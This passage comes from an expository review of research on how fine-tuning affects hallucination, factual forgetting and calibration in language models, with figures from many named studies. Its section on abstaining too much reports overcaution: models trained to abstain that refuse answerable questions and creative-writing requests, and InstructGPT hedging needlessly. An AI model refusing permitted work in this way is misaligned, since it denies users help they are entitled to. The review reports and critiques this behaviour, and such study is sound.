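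The researchers compared several ways of removing unfamiliar material, including an existing filter that cuts claims that the base model assigns a low probability. They asked each fine-tuned model for biographies of 500 people with Wikipedia pages and checked every claim against those pages. Wikipedia supported 36.0% of the model's claims after ordinary fine-tuning and 45.1% after fine-tuning on the filtered answers. The numbers of supported claims (5,061 and 5,043) and refusals (4 and 3) hardly changed. By these figures, removing unfamiliar claims from the demonstrations reduced unsupported claims by about a third, from about 9,000 to about 6,100, but did not teach the model to abstain.

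In another test, Becker and colleagues varied only the share of known claims in the answers. Every version of the training data had the same prompts, with 1,777 answers and 302 refusals.

| Known claims among factual claims in training answers | Refusals out of 500 biographies | Supported claims | Share of claims supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 214 | 2,679 | 51.8% |
| 50% | 13 | 4,268 | 39.5% |
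| 0% | 4 | 3,680 | 39.1% |

The number of refusals in the training data stayed the same, but the model's own refusals fell from 214 to 4. When the answers contain only claims the model knows, the examples teach it to say what it knows and otherwise refuse. Filling the answers with unknown claims obscures the connection between refusing and not knowing, much as in Kang and colleagues' random control. All three versions came from the same rewriting process, so a more assured tone is unlikely to explain the difference. This favors Schulman's explanation over the idea that fine-tuning merely selects a confident style.

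Most of the harm was already present when half the claims were unknown. The answers also got shorter as the share of known claims fell, from an average of 16.5 claims to 12.6, because there were fewer unknown claims to choose from. The test covered one small model and one dataset, but it is stronger evidence for the fourth premise of the imitation argument than relabeling alone.

Liu, Jaakkola and colleagues (2024), in *Fictitious Synthetic Data Can Improve LLM Factuality via Prerequisite Learning*, change the model's knowledge to fit the demonstrations rather than the reverse. They first train a small set of added weights on the facts that the demonstrations need. They then freeze those weights, train a separate set on the demonstrations, and discard the weights that hold the facts. If the demonstrations are biographies, for example, the model's weights already contain the facts about each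 person when it is trained on that person's biography.

The method works even with invented people. The researchers write several versions of the facts about the same person, store each version in its own set of weights, and train the model to answer differently depending on which set is in place. The model can do this only by using the stored facts, and this behavior carried over to what it had learned in pretraining. Liu and colleagues report more accurate short answers and long texts than with earlier methods. We would expect this result if the mismatch between demonstrations and the model's knowledge causes hallucination, though their method also changes other parts of training.

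### Rewards and long answers

Relabeling long answers claim by claim would be expensive, so for these Kang and colleagues turned to reinforcement learning.

They first checked that rewards affect the blind guess the same way labels do. On MMLU and TriviaQA, a correct answer earned 2 points and a wrong one lost 3. The models guessed on unfamiliar questions when abstaining also lost 3 points, since a guess had some chance of being right, but abstained when doing so lost nothing. On a four-option question, a random guess earns −1.75 points on average, which is better than −3 but worse than 0.

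The experiments on biographies and on plots of films and books used a reward model, a second model that scores the answers. A reward model can hallucinate too. If the true claims in its training data include many that it cannot recognize as true, it learns to give high scores to unfamiliar claims in general. The model it scores then learns to invent details, because they receive high scores.

Kang and colleagues therefore trained one reward model on text by GPT-3.5, which had learned facts that Llama 2 hadn't, and another on text by Llama 2 itself. Llama 2's claims about unfamiliar topics are usually wrong, so the second reward model, which they called conservative, learned to give such claims low scores. An automated fact-checker scored the training text for both models, giving 2 points for each true fact and −3 for each false one.

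| Share of facts that were true | Biographies | Plots |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 47% | 45% |
| Reinforcement learning, standard reward model | 53% | 54% |
| Reinforcement learning, conservative reward model | 64% | 80% |

The conservative version produced at least as many true facts as the supervised fine-tuned model and far fewer false ones. When asked about *Sam and Friends*, an early puppet show, the supervised model described a small yellow dog who lived with a boy named Jimmy. The conservative version wrote only that the show was a series of short films featuring puppets.

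These results fit the hypothesis but don't isolate it as well as the TriviaQA test does. The conservative reward model also learned from text much more like the text it later scored, which alone might have made its scores more accurate.

### Replacing human answers with the model's own

If unfamiliar facts in human answers cause hallucination, a developer could instead fine-tune the base model on answers it wrote itself, as Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024) did in *FLAME*. In a pilot study, they gave Llama 2 7B retrieved documents while it wrote biographies, which raised the share of correct facts from 39.1% to 55.4%. They then fine-tuned one copy of the model on these biographies and another on biographies it had written without documents. When both copies wrote without documents, the first got 35.7% of its facts right and the second got 37.9%.

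The gap is small, but it is the reverse of what the quality of the training text would suggest. Preference tuning produced a much larger gap. The model made 34.9 false claims per biography when the researchers trained it to prefer the document-based biographies to its own, and 20.7 when they used only its own biographies and trained it to prefer the more accurate ones.

The main experiment used Llama 2 70B and 3,200 instructions with human answers. The table gives averages per biography for 183 people.

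| Llama 2 70B | Correct facts | False facts |
|---|---|---|
| Base model with five example biographies in the prompt | 15.3 | 13.5 |
| Fine-tuned on human answers | 21.1 | 26.8 |
| Fine-tuned on its own answers | 19.6 | 20.6 |
| Fine-tuned on its own answers to factual prompts and human answers to the rest | 19.9 | 19.5 |

Fine-tuning on human answers doubled the number of false facts, but the number of correct facts also rose because the model wrote more. Longer output therefore explains part of the increase in false facts. Fine-tuning on the model's own answers added about 7 false facts to the base model's 13.5, while fine-tuning on human answers added about 13. The remaining 6 or so can be attributed to the unfamiliar facts in the human answers and any other differences between the two sets of answers. The mixed version was more accurate than the model trained on human answers and followed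 instructions about as well.

This remedy didn't work when Becker and colleagues reproduced it with Qwen 3 4B. The share of supported claims in biographies was 34.0%, slightly below the 36.0% from ordinary fine-tuning. A base model's own answers contain guesses, so training on them reinforces guessing, and a 4-billion-parameter model probably guesses more often than one with 70 billion. When Becker and colleagues checked the model's answers against Wikipedia and removed the unsupported claims before training, the share rose to 42.3%.

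### Imitating a stronger model

Schulman predicted that small models trained on ChatGPT's answers would learn to hallucinate more. A month after his lecture, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) reported on such models in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, having fine-tuned Meta's LLaMA models on conversations that people had shared online. Human raters judged about 70% of the best model's replies to be at least as good as ChatGPT's. The share of replies that GPT-4 rated as authoritative in tone rose from 57% to 98% or more.

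Accuracy, however, fell. On Natural Questions, a set of factual questions that people had typed into Google, the 7-billion-parameter model dropped from 17% to 10% and the 13-billion-parameter model from 20% to 15%, while ChatGPT scored 31%. The models had learned ChatGPT's style without its knowledge. Gudibande and colleagues cite Schulman's argument when they suggest that developers may want to avoid imitating better models.

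The experiment doesn't quite test his prediction, though, because it measured how often the models were right, not how often they guessed where they would once have hedged. A fall from 17% to 10% also means the model missed questions it used to get right, so it may have lost facts, as Kaplan and colleagues found in other models. Gudibande and colleagues attribute such declines to the mismatch between conversational training data and short-answer tests.

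One of their results seems to contradict Schulman. They had ChatGPT write 6,000 questions in the style of Natural Questions, with answers, and fine-tuned the models on those. Accuracy rose to 22% and 27%. Some of the answers must have been unfamiliar to the smaller models, yet training on the set helped. But guessing never lowers accuracy compared with abstaining, so the models could have improved while also guessing more. The study also didn't compare them with copies trained only on familiar answers.

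Later results on distillation, in which a student model learns from a teacher model, are also mixed. *Distillation Traps and Guards* (2026) reports that students can inherit overconfidence from teachers trained with reinforcement learning, most often on questions that require factual knowledge. But it examined questions that the students had usually answered correctly before distillation, so the errors aren't simply guesses about facts the students never knew.

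In *Smoothing Out Hallucinations* (2025), student models trained on the teacher's full set of probabilities mostly hallucinated less than those fine-tuned on single answers. When the teacher spreads probability over several words, the student gets some information about uncertainty, although that uncertainty is the teacher's and not its own. Part of the evidence comes from summarizing news articles, where the facts are in the prompt, so the imitation argument wouldn't predict much harm there.

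### Abstaining too much, or only on cue

Training a model to abstain can make it refuse questions it could have answered. The cutoffs in Kang and colleagues' TriviaQA experiment make this almost unavoidable, because if the base model got a question right in 5 of 12 attempts, it was trained to say that it didn't know.

Becker and colleagues' strictest method removes every claim that fails the five-question test and substitutes a refusal if too little is left. Wikipedia supported 56.2% of the resulting model's claims in biographies, up from 36.0%. But the model refused to write 252 of the 500 biographies, and the number of supported claims fell from 5,061 to 2,561. Most of these refusals were for people the ordinary model hallucinated about. On a broader test, the strict method also made the model refuse some requests about well-known subjects.

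They also gave the models a set of questions, half of which had no answer because they contained made-up concepts. The strict method raised the refusal rate on those from 51% to 79%. The paper's precision figures imply that refusals of the answerable half also rose, from about 24% to about 47%. Some of these refusals may have been right, since a small model may not know the answer to an answerable question. But lack of knowledge doesn't justify the model's refusal of 30 prompts on a test of following instructions, most of which asked for creative writing.

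The opposite failure is a model that abstains only in circumstances like those in training. *R-Tuning* (2023), an early version of the relabeling method, found that learning to refuse carried over to new tasks, and called it a "meta-skill". But the model in *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) apparently learned to abstain only when told to. Half of its training prompts included an instruction to say "I don't know" when a question had no answer. When the researchers left this instruction out of the test prompts, the model's accuracy on unanswerable questions fell to zero.

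Larger models don't necessarily avoid these problems. *Abstain-R1* (2026) found that abstention did not improve steadily with size among instruction-tuned models, while a 3-billion-parameter model trained to abstain matched or beat much larger ones. Nearly all the controlled experiments on unfamiliar demonstrations used models with 7 billion parameters or fewer, and *FLAME*'s 70-billion-parameter model dates from 2023. A current frontier model has learned far more, so fewer demonstrations should be unfamiliar to it, and those that remain may well affect it differently.

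### Where the wrong answer comes from

These experiments could also mean that fine-tuning only determines whether a model states a guess, and that the guess itself comes from pretraining. The yellow dog in *Sam and Friends* fits this reading. The model was fine-tuned on opening sentences from Wikipedia articles about other films and books, so it presumably pieced the dog together from pretraining text about children's shows.

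The invented plot also doesn't look like a blind guess that ignores the question, because it suits the title. The TriviaQA experiment can't settle this, since it counts wrong answers without comparing their content with the training answers. On MMLU, however, the preference for B and C did come from fine-tuning. Demonstrations can determine which wrong answer the model gives when a question has only a few possible answers, but when there are thousands, they probably determine little more than the answer's form and level of detail.

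The error counts in *FLAME* support the same conclusion. With example biographies in its prompt, Llama 2 7B made 22.0 false claims per biography before any fine-tuning. It made 21.8 after training on its own biographies and 23.7 after training on the ones written using documents. Almost all the errors could therefore occur without fine-tuning, although the examples in the prompt were themselves demonstrations of answering.

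Even if all the wrong content comes from pretraining, the demonstrations affect how much of it reaches the user. In Becker and colleagues' experiment, the same base model refused to write either 4 or 214 biographies, depending on whether its training answers contained facts it knew. But in the biographies it did write after training only on known facts, 48% of the claims lacked support. The test for known facts was fairly lenient, so the training answers may have included some unfamiliar claims. More likely, a base model that starts a biography already tends to fill in a birthplace and a career whether or not it knows them.

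## Why fine-tuning on new facts makes models lose old ones

Training a model on new facts can also make it lose facts it learned earlier, a problem called factual forgetting. For example, after a developer trains a model on the locations of several thousand obscure villages, the model may start putting well-known cities in the wrong country.

Gekhman and colleagues measured the effect with PaLM 2-S and questions built from Wikidata, a public database of facts. They first sorted the questions into highly known, maybe known, weakly known and unknown. The results supported this sorting, since no model got more than 3.2% of the unknown test questions right, even after fine-tuning.

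They then built fine-tuning sets of 6,142 questions and varied the share of unknown ones from 0 to 100%. The test questions were about other subjects, so the model couldn't answer them by recalling training answers. Each run made 50 passes over the data, enough for the model to memorize every example.

The more unknown examples a set contained, the lower the model's accuracy. The sets were all the same size, so those with more unknown examples also had fewer known ones, which alone might have explained the lower accuracy. Gekhman and colleagues therefore also trained on only the known examples from each set. Removing the unknown examples made almost no difference after 5 to 10 passes through the data, when accuracy peaked, but after 50 passes the models trained without them were much more accurate.

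The delay arises because models learn unknown examples slowly. At the peak, a model could reproduce most of the known training answers but only a small fraction of the unknown ones. Gekhman and colleagues summarized the relationship with a fitted line:

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × (known examples learned ÷ all examples) − 8.3 × (unknown examples learned ÷ all examples)

The fitted line accounts for 86% of the variation in accuracy, measured as a percentage. When half the examples are unknown, the line predicts 40.6% accuracy for a model that has learned only the known half and 36.4% for one that has learned both halves. In the run with this mixture, accuracy fell from a peak of 43.0% to 38.8% after 50 passes. Both measured figures are about 2.4 points above the predictions, but the drop is the same 4.2 points.

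The damage also spread to kinds of question absent from the fine-tuning data, such as who founded a company. The fitted line for these questions has an intercept of 36.2 and coefficients of 3.2 for known examples and −3.0 for unknown ones, so the effect was less than half as large as on the kinds of question in the data.

### Wrong answers in place of right ones

Accuracy fell most on the facts the model had answered most reliably before fine-tuning. This table shows the accuracy of a model fine-tuned only on unknown examples.

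| Test questions | At peak accuracy | After 50 passes |
|---|---|---|
| Highly known | 95.6% | 55.8% |
| Maybe known | 52.9% | 36.6% |
| Weakly known | 6.5% | 12.2% |
| Unknown | 0.6% | 3.2% |

Long training alone didn't cause the forgetting, since a model that made 50 passes over highly known examples still got 98.4% of the highly known test questions right. But fine-tuning on maybe-known facts gave a higher peak overall accuracy than fine-tuning on highly known ones (43.6% against 40.5%), mainly because the model got better at recalling other maybe-known facts. Filtering out all but the facts a model is surest of therefore lowers the overall accuracy it can reach.

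With the half-and-half mixture, the model answered every test question both at peak accuracy and at the end of training, so the fall from 43.0% to 38.8% can't come from guesses replacing abstentions.

Gekhman and colleagues also changed the answers to the unknown examples to "I don't know". The model then answered 58.7% of the questions at the peak and 55.6% at the end, and 61.8% of its answers were right both times. The share of all questions it answered correctly fell from 36.3% to 34.4%, about half the earlier loss. At the end, it answered about 21% of all questions wrongly, compared with 61% for the model trained on the original answers. Like Kang and colleagues' relabeling, this experiment doesn't separate the effect of practicing abstaining from the effect of removing the unfamiliar answers.

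### Three explanations

Gekhman and colleagues thought fine-tuning on new facts probably made models worse at unrelated questions by teaching them to give answers that their knowledge doesn't support. Kaplan and colleagues tested this explanation against two others.

They first reproduced the effect in three open models, training on 8,000 highly known and 8,000 unknown facts and testing on other highly known facts. In the smallest model, Qwen 2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters, test accuracy rose to 93% as the model learned the question format, then fell to 78% as it learned the unknown facts. When trained only on known facts, it ended at 96%. The other two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, ended 11 to 12 points lower when trained with the unknown facts than without them.

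If the cause is a habit learned through behavior cloning, Kaplan and colleagues expect any set of unknown facts to do similar damage. If the cause is limited capacity, new facts displace old ones, and the damage should grow with the number of new facts, whatever they are about. If the cause is interference, the network stores similar facts in overlapping ways, so learning a new fact alters the facts most like it.

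To test these predictions against each other, they taught the 1.5-billion-parameter model which countries a set of invented places were in. Some places had names made by recombining pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena" from Bergamo and Pasadena. Others had random identifiers, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". Both groups had the same question, possible answers and training procedure, and the model learned all the new facts in each.

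With a million name-like places, accuracy on real places fell by 39 points. With random identifiers, it fell by 0 to 4 points at every scale from a thousand to a million facts.

Kaplan and colleagues then made intermediate names by replacing one or two pieces of each name-like place name with pieces of identifiers. Before fine-tuning, they measured how similar the base model's internal representations of each kind of name were to those of real cities, on a scale where 1 means the two point in the same direction. They then taught the model 10,000 facts about places with each kind of name.

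| Invented places | Similarity to real cities | Accuracy lost on real places |
|---|---|---|
| Random identifiers | 0.45 | 2.1 points |
| Names with two pieces replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
| Names with one piece replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| Name-like places | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

In another test with a million facts, Kaplan and colleagues paired the places with real countries, invented countries or random labels. The loss was 38 to 41 points for name-like places and about 4 points for identifiers, whichever kind of answer they used.

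These results count strongly against limited capacity as the cause here, though it was never very likely. Specifying one of about 200 countries takes less than 8 bits, so a million answers take about 8 million bits, and the network has 1.5 billion parameters. Limited capacity could still be a problem in pretraining, when a model has far more to store.

### How learning one fact can change another

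Kaplan and colleagues explain the pattern with a simple model of memory. Each place *x* has a list of numbers *k*ₓ, called its key, and each country *y* has a list *u*ᵧ. The memory is a matrix *W*, and the score of country *y* for place *x* is

score = *u*ᵧ · *W k*ₓ

The answer is the country with the highest score. One training step on a new place *n* in country *a* adds η(*u*ₐ − *ū*)*k*ₙᵀ to *W*. Here η is the learning rate and *ū* is the average of the country lists, weighted by the probabilities the model currently gives them. For an old place *o*, the score of country *y* therefore changes by

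change = η × [*u*ᵧ · (*u*ₐ − *ū*)] × [*k*ₙ · *k*ₒ]

The first bracket depends only on the countries. The second is the overlap between the two places' keys, and if it is zero, the old place's scores don't change.

Suppose that Italy leads Greece by 2 points in the scores for Milan. The model then learns that Bergadena is in Greece, which moves Greece up by 4 points relative to Italy in the scores for Bergadena. If Milan's key has an overlap of 0.7 with Bergadena's, Greece gains 2.8 points on Italy for Milan too, and the model now puts Milan in Greece. With an overlap of 0.1, Greece gains only 0.4 points and the answer stays right. (These numbers are invented.)

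When a model learns many new facts, their effects on an old one partly cancel. The net effect grows roughly with the square root of *S*, where *S* is the number of new facts multiplied by their average squared overlap with the old one. The old fact is more likely to be lost when *S* is large and when the right answer originally had a small lead over other answers. This fits another result from Kaplan and colleagues, that accuracy fell more on facts the model had only maybe known, from about 64% to 43%.

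One comparison doesn't seem to fit this account. If the similarities in the table are taken as the overlaps, a million identifiers give an *S* of at least 0.45² × 1,000,000, or about 200,000. For 10,000 name-like places, *S* can't exceed 10,000. The identifiers should therefore have done more damage, but they caused a loss of at most 4 points, while the name-like places caused a loss of 10.3. One possible reason is that a network's internal representations often have a large component in common, which would make the similarities between unrelated things overstate their overlaps.

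The algebra also treats the keys as fixed, although the researchers found that the representations of real places shifted during training. Kaplan and colleagues present the account as qualitative. It gives a good reason why resemblance should matter but can't yet predict how much a model will forget.

### What the result says about behavior cloning

The name-like places and the identifiers both trained the model to name a country it had no way of knowing. But they caused very different amounts of forgetting, so a general habit of answering without knowledge can't be the main cause.

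The model might still learn a narrower habit of picking a country more or less arbitrarily for names that look like Bergadena, while treating identifiers as a separate case. Milan looks more like Bergadena than like an identifier, so this habit would also do more damage after training on name-like places than on identifiers. The wrong answers could help distinguish the two explanations. Interference should tend to move Milan to the countries of the invented places it most resembles, while an arbitrary habit should spread the errors over all the countries in the training data.

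Kaplan and colleagues' measurements inside the network favor interference as the explanation. The representations of real places shifted by about 5% while the model learned the question format. The shift stayed at about 5% when the model learned identifiers, but reached about 11% when it learned name-like places. So training on the new names altered how the network represented the old ones, though a change of habit might have the same effect.

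These results don't test whether behavior cloning makes models answer questions they never knew the answers to, because Kaplan and colleagues count a wrong answer as a hallucination only if the model used to get the question right. Their measure would miss a model that used to say it had never heard of some village and now confidently places it in Peru. Schulman's argument and Becker and colleagues' evidence on refusals both concern that kind of change, so these results don't weaken either one.

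### When every example of a kind is new

Known facts in the training data can protect a model, depending on where they appear. Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, invented 3,000 people, each with a birth year, a death year, a university and a major. They taught Qwen 2.5 1.5B the biographies of 2,000 of these people through further pretraining, then fine-tuned it on questions about 1,000 of those 2,000 and kept the other 1,000 for testing. In four other versions of the fine-tuning data, they replaced all the questions about one attribute, such as birth year, with questions about people the model had never seen.

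Accuracy on the replaced attribute fell from an average of 54% to 25%. It fell by only about 1.5 points on the other three attributes, for which the training data still contained known facts. On questions about real people, places and works, it fell from 19.9% to 16.4%.

The researchers also varied the share of one attribute's questions that they replaced with unknown ones. When they kept the remaining known questions in the data, accuracy declined slowly until unknown ones dominated. When they deleted the known questions, accuracy dropped sharply even if they had replaced only 5%. A few new facts therefore did more harm when the data had no known facts about the same attribute. Tests with real facts showed the same pattern.

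This comparison probably exaggerates the harm from the new facts. Removing the known birth-year examples also removes training in recalling birth years, so the drop in accuracy combines the effect of that loss with the harm from the new facts. Gekhman and colleagues' comparison of fine-tuning with and without the unknown examples is a cleaner test of that harm.

Dang and colleagues also looked at attention, which a network uses to draw on earlier words when it produces the next one. As the share of unknown examples rose, the model paid less attention to the person's name in the question. When they added a penalty that kept the attention layers' outputs close to their values before fine-tuning, the model lost less accuracy on the replaced attribute and on the questions about real things. But on the questions about real things, attention to names fell even further with the penalty, so reduced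 attention to names can't fully explain the loss of accuracy.

This resembles Kang and colleagues' "blind guess". Here, the model would ignore the name and give a common birth year. Training examples about people whose birth years the model already knows prevent this, because they reward the model for using the name.

The timing also fits this explanation. Dang and colleagues trained for three passes by default and describe 20 as enough for the model to learn most of the new facts, so the damage came well before it had memorized them. The model that Zucchet and colleagues trained from scratch also lost old facts before it had learned many new ones. Interference from stored facts should build up more gradually.

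But PaLM 2-S, trained only on unknown examples, still got 95.6% of highly known questions right after several passes. Gekhman and colleagues chose the pass with the highest accuracy, while Dang and colleagues used a fixed number of passes. Dang and colleagues had also implanted their facts just before fine-tuning, which may have made those facts easier to disturb. Fine-tuning may well have two effects: the model quickly learns to ignore the name when a whole kind of fact is new, and interference grows as the model memorizes. If so, Kaplan and colleagues' main experiment would show mostly interference, since half of its training examples were known facts of the same kinds.

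Dang and colleagues also studied how the damage spreads between questions. They trained the model on reasoning tasks about unknown people, such as working out whether someone's birth year is odd, and then tested it on variants of each task.

| Variant of the training question | Drop in performance (%) |
|---|---|
| Identical | 25.6 |
| Similar words, same meaning | 18.8 |
| Similar words, different meaning | 16.6 |
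| Different words, same meaning | 6.7 |
| Different words, different meaning | 5.9 |

Shared wording mattered much more than shared meaning, so it may also contribute to the result that Kaplan and colleagues describe as an effect of semantic overlap. Bergadena resembles a real city partly because its name contains pieces of real cities' names. Replacing those pieces with bits of identifiers removes the shared text as well as any resemblance in meaning. Testing an invented place with an entirely unfamiliar name, described in the prompt as a city, would help to separate the two.

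### Facts that are still there

A model that can no longer produce a fact may still have it stored. Dang and colleagues trained a model on unknown facts, then on a small batch of known ones. When this batch made up 20% of the data, accuracy on the test questions came close to that of a model trained only on known facts. Shuffling the same known and unknown examples together helped much less. The known examples were about other people, so they couldn't have supplied the missing birth years. Much of the knowledge must have survived, and the late training made it usable again.

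Even ordinary models store answers they don't produce. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, sampled 1,000 answers per question from each of three models and trained a simple classifier to judge answers from the models' internal states. For 9% of the questions, the classifier ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model hadn't produced it in any of the 1,000 samples. An example that counts as unknown because the model never answered it correctly in a few dozen samples may therefore be partly familiar. Kaplan and colleagues acknowledge that some of the forgetting they measured may be failure to recall facts the model still stores.

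Some of the changes fine-tuning makes to a network also seem unnecessary. Ye, Yang and colleagues (2025) found in *Analyzing the Effects of Supervised Fine-Tuning on Model Knowledge* that models fine-tuned on 1,920 examples did up to 14% worse on factual questions than those fine-tuned on only 240. Up to 90% of the parameter changes didn't improve the models' knowledge, and undoing them could raise accuracy, depending on the training data.

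### Learning new facts without losing old ones

Early stopping avoided most of the loss in Gekhman and colleagues' experiment, but only because training ended before the model had learned the new facts. Kaplan and colleagues got a similar result by updating only the network's attention layers. Their 1.5-billion-parameter model learned the question format and kept 93.1% accuracy on held-out facts, but it learned just 1% of the new ones. This method suits a developer who wants to change how a model responds without teaching it new facts.

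For developers who do want to add facts, Kaplan and colleagues propose self-distillation, in which a model learns partly from an earlier copy of itself. They train the model on known facts for one pass, freeze a copy, and continue with the full mixture. From then on, the loss includes a penalty for moving away from the copy's probabilities:

loss = ordinary loss + λ × (difference from the copy's probabilities)

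where λ sets the strength of the penalty. The model learned 93.4% of the new facts, compared with 94.6% in ordinary fine-tuning, and its accuracy on held-out facts ended about 2 points below the peak instead of 15.

Methods that limit how much the weights change, rather than the outputs, recovered at most about 5 of the 15 points. In the memory model, a limit on the size of a change applies equally to all old facts, while a penalty on the outputs directly opposes the score shifts that make one answer overtake another. The penalty worked nearly as well when it covered only the copy's 76 most probable tokens at each position, but didn't help when it covered 76 random ones.

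"Self-distillation" covers several methods, which *Disentangling Self-Distillation* (2026) sorts partly by whether the teacher or the student generates the text and whether the teacher stays fixed. *MixSD* (2026) starts from the hypothesis that forgetting comes from training on text to which the base model assigns low probability. This hypothesis probably isn't enough to explain Kaplan and colleagues' results, because random labels caused hardly any more forgetting than real countries, though the labels must have been far less probable answers.

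Kaplan and colleagues also fine-tuned the same small model on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a set of general instructions and answers in which facts appear only incidentally. They tested the fine-tuned model on 229 facts that the base model knew well.

| Training on Alpaca | Accuracy on known facts at the end | Change from the highest accuracy in any run | Change from the base model |
|---|---|---|---|
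| Ordinary fine-tuning | 79.5% | −7.4 points | −2.6 points |
| Self-distillation | 85.2% | −1.7 points | +3.1 points |
| Attention layers only | 86.0% | −0.9 points | +4.3 points |

The size of the loss depends a lot on the starting point. Ordinary fine-tuning first raised accuracy from 82.1% to 86.9% over three passes, probably because the model was adapting to the question format, and then lowered it to 79.5% by the fifth. This was a drop of 7.4 points from the peak but 2.6 points from the base model, or about six questions out of 229. Forgetting in this more realistic setting was much milder than in the experiments designed to produce it, though a model fine-tuned on a large body of specialist facts could lose considerably more.

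## What changes between the base model and the assistant

Fine-tuning on unfamiliar demonstrations can make a model guess more, and fine-tuning on new facts can make it lose old ones. Neither result shows whether a finished assistant states more falsehoods than its base model, because post-training also teaches models to follow instructions, hedge and decline to answer. In 2023, a reader of Goldberg's essay objected that OpenAI's figures for InstructGPT, an early assistant based on GPT-3, contradicted Schulman's argument. In those figures, which Schulman helped produce, the model hallucinated less after supervised fine-tuning than before it, and reinforcement learning then increased its hallucinations.

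### The InstructGPT figures

OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), which announced the InstructGPT models, summarized contractors' ratings of replies to real customer prompts. It reported hallucination rates of 41.4% for GPT-3, 7.8% after supervised fine-tuning and 17.2% for InstructGPT, which also went through reinforcement learning. The full paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), put InstructGPT's rate at 21%. The published rates combine three model sizes. One reader who looked at the graphs for each size said that the supervised model hallucinated less than InstructGPT only at the largest size, 175 billion parameters.

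But "hallucination" has a narrower meaning here. The contractors marked whether a reply made up information on a closed-domain task, where the answer should come from text in the prompt. This includes adding details to a summary that aren't in the article, but not recalling someone's birthday wrongly from memory.

Goldberg's essay notes that the imitation argument doesn't cover such tasks, because the prompt already contains what the demonstrator saw. Schulman could therefore be right about recalled facts even though supervised fine-tuning reduced this kind of hallucination. The figures don't test the pretraining explanation either, since the model doesn't need to have learned a fact that is in the prompt.

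GPT-3 was also at a disadvantage in the comparison because it often didn't attempt the task. When asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, it continued with a list of similar requests, about gravity, relativity and the big bang. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of prompts probably disadvantaged it too, since most came from customers using earlier InstructGPT models. Some of GPT-3's 41% hallucination rate may reflect a failure to recognize a request for a summary.

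That explanation doesn't account for the increase from 7.8% to 17.2%, because both models follow instructions. Raters may have preferred fuller replies, which leave more room for invented details, but the figures don't show whether this caused the increase.

### Questions the model answers from memory

An appendix to the InstructGPT paper allows a better comparison for recalled facts. Ouyang and colleagues tested each stage on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 short questions that tend to elicit popular misconceptions, such as whether coughing can stop a heart attack. In one version of the test, the prompt included six example questions with answers and an instruction to reply "I have no comment" unless the model was completely certain. Models trained for the task judged whether each reply was true, and whether it was both true and informative. Declining to comment counts as true but uninformative.

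| Model with 175 billion parameters | True and informative | True but uninformative | False |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 24.2% | 19.6% | 56.2% |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 20.6% | 64.6% | 14.8% |
| After reinforcement learning | 58.8% | 35.6% | 5.6% |
| After reinforcement learning mixed with pretraining text | 31.5% | 29.5% | 39.0% |

Supervised fine-tuning cut false replies by 41 points, mostly because the model attempted fewer questions. If we count every false or informative reply as an attempt, the share of questions attempted fell from 80% to 35%. Before fine-tuning, GPT-3 was wrong in 70% of its attempts. If it had declined at random until it attempted only 35% of the questions, its false replies would have fallen by about 31 points, to about 25% of all questions. The other 10 points came from being right more often when it answered. If we scored only useful answers, the model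 would look slightly worse after supervised fine-tuning.

The last row of the table is the version that OpenAI calls InstructGPT. OpenAI added training on pretraining text to its reinforcement learning because the models had become worse at some standard language tasks. InstructGPT gave far more false replies than the version without that text, as it did at both smaller sizes. This fits the pretraining explanation, since the loss on ordinary text penalizes a model for abstaining more often than people do in that text. But the added text may instead have made the model worse at following the instruction to decline.

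TruthfulQA is a poor test of rare facts because it asks about popular misconceptions, which appear often in text. Some of its questions were also chosen because GPT-3 got them wrong. When Ouyang and colleagues left those questions out, however, the advantage of the reinforcement-learning models shrank by only a couple of percentage points.

The results also don't isolate the effect of unfamiliar answers, because OpenAI told its contractors to reward humility about uncertain facts. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that this made the models hedge too much. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT replied that there was no way to predict it accurately.

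Other fine-tuning data can have the opposite effect. *A Closer Look at the Limitations of Instruction Tuning* (2024) reports that fine-tuning all of a model's parameters on instructions made it hallucinate more, with wrong words borrowed from the fine-tuning data. Training only a small set of added weights taught the model little beyond style. Whether supervised fine-tuning raises or lowers hallucination therefore seems to depend on the demonstrated answers, the training method and the test questions.

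### Calibration before and after post-training

Error counts don't separate what a model knows from how often it answers. Calibration avoids part of this problem because it compares a model's confidence with its accuracy and can be measured even if the model never abstains.

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues studied Anthropic's base models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters. On multiple-choice questions with lettered options, the probabilities the largest models gave to the letters closely matched how often those letters were right. Calibration improved with model size and with worked examples in the prompt. It got worse when the researchers replaced one option with "none of the above", which a model can choose correctly only by judging that every other option is wrong.

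Anthropic's models looked miscalibrated after reinforcement learning from human feedback, but dividing their scores by 2.5 (the "temperature") before turning them into probabilities fixed most of this. With two options, this lowers a confidence of 99% to about 86%. It never changes which option comes first, so reinforcement learning had mostly exaggerated the models' confidence without destroying the information behind it.

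OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 described a similar change. The base model's confidence closely matched its accuracy on multiple-choice exam questions, but the match was looser after post-training. A single temperature doesn't always correct this, because the shift can vary from one prediction to another. *Calibrating Language Models with Adaptive Temperature Scaling* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2024) therefore introduced a trained method that chooses a temperature for each token. It improved calibration by 10–50% over earlier corrections on three benchmarks.

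These results mostly concern questions with a fixed list of options. Nakkiran and colleagues extended the comparison to open-ended questions by measuring calibration over the meanings of answers. They ran more than 650 tests on models from the Qwen, Gemini, Mistral and Llama families, using two sets of math problems and two sets of factual questions. Each prompt contained five worked examples, and each model answered every question 50 times.

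Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, whether in a word or a full sentence. Even models with a billion parameters or fewer were well calibrated, and more accurate models were no better calibrated than less accurate ones. Many of the post-trained models were miscalibrated, usually because they were overconfident.

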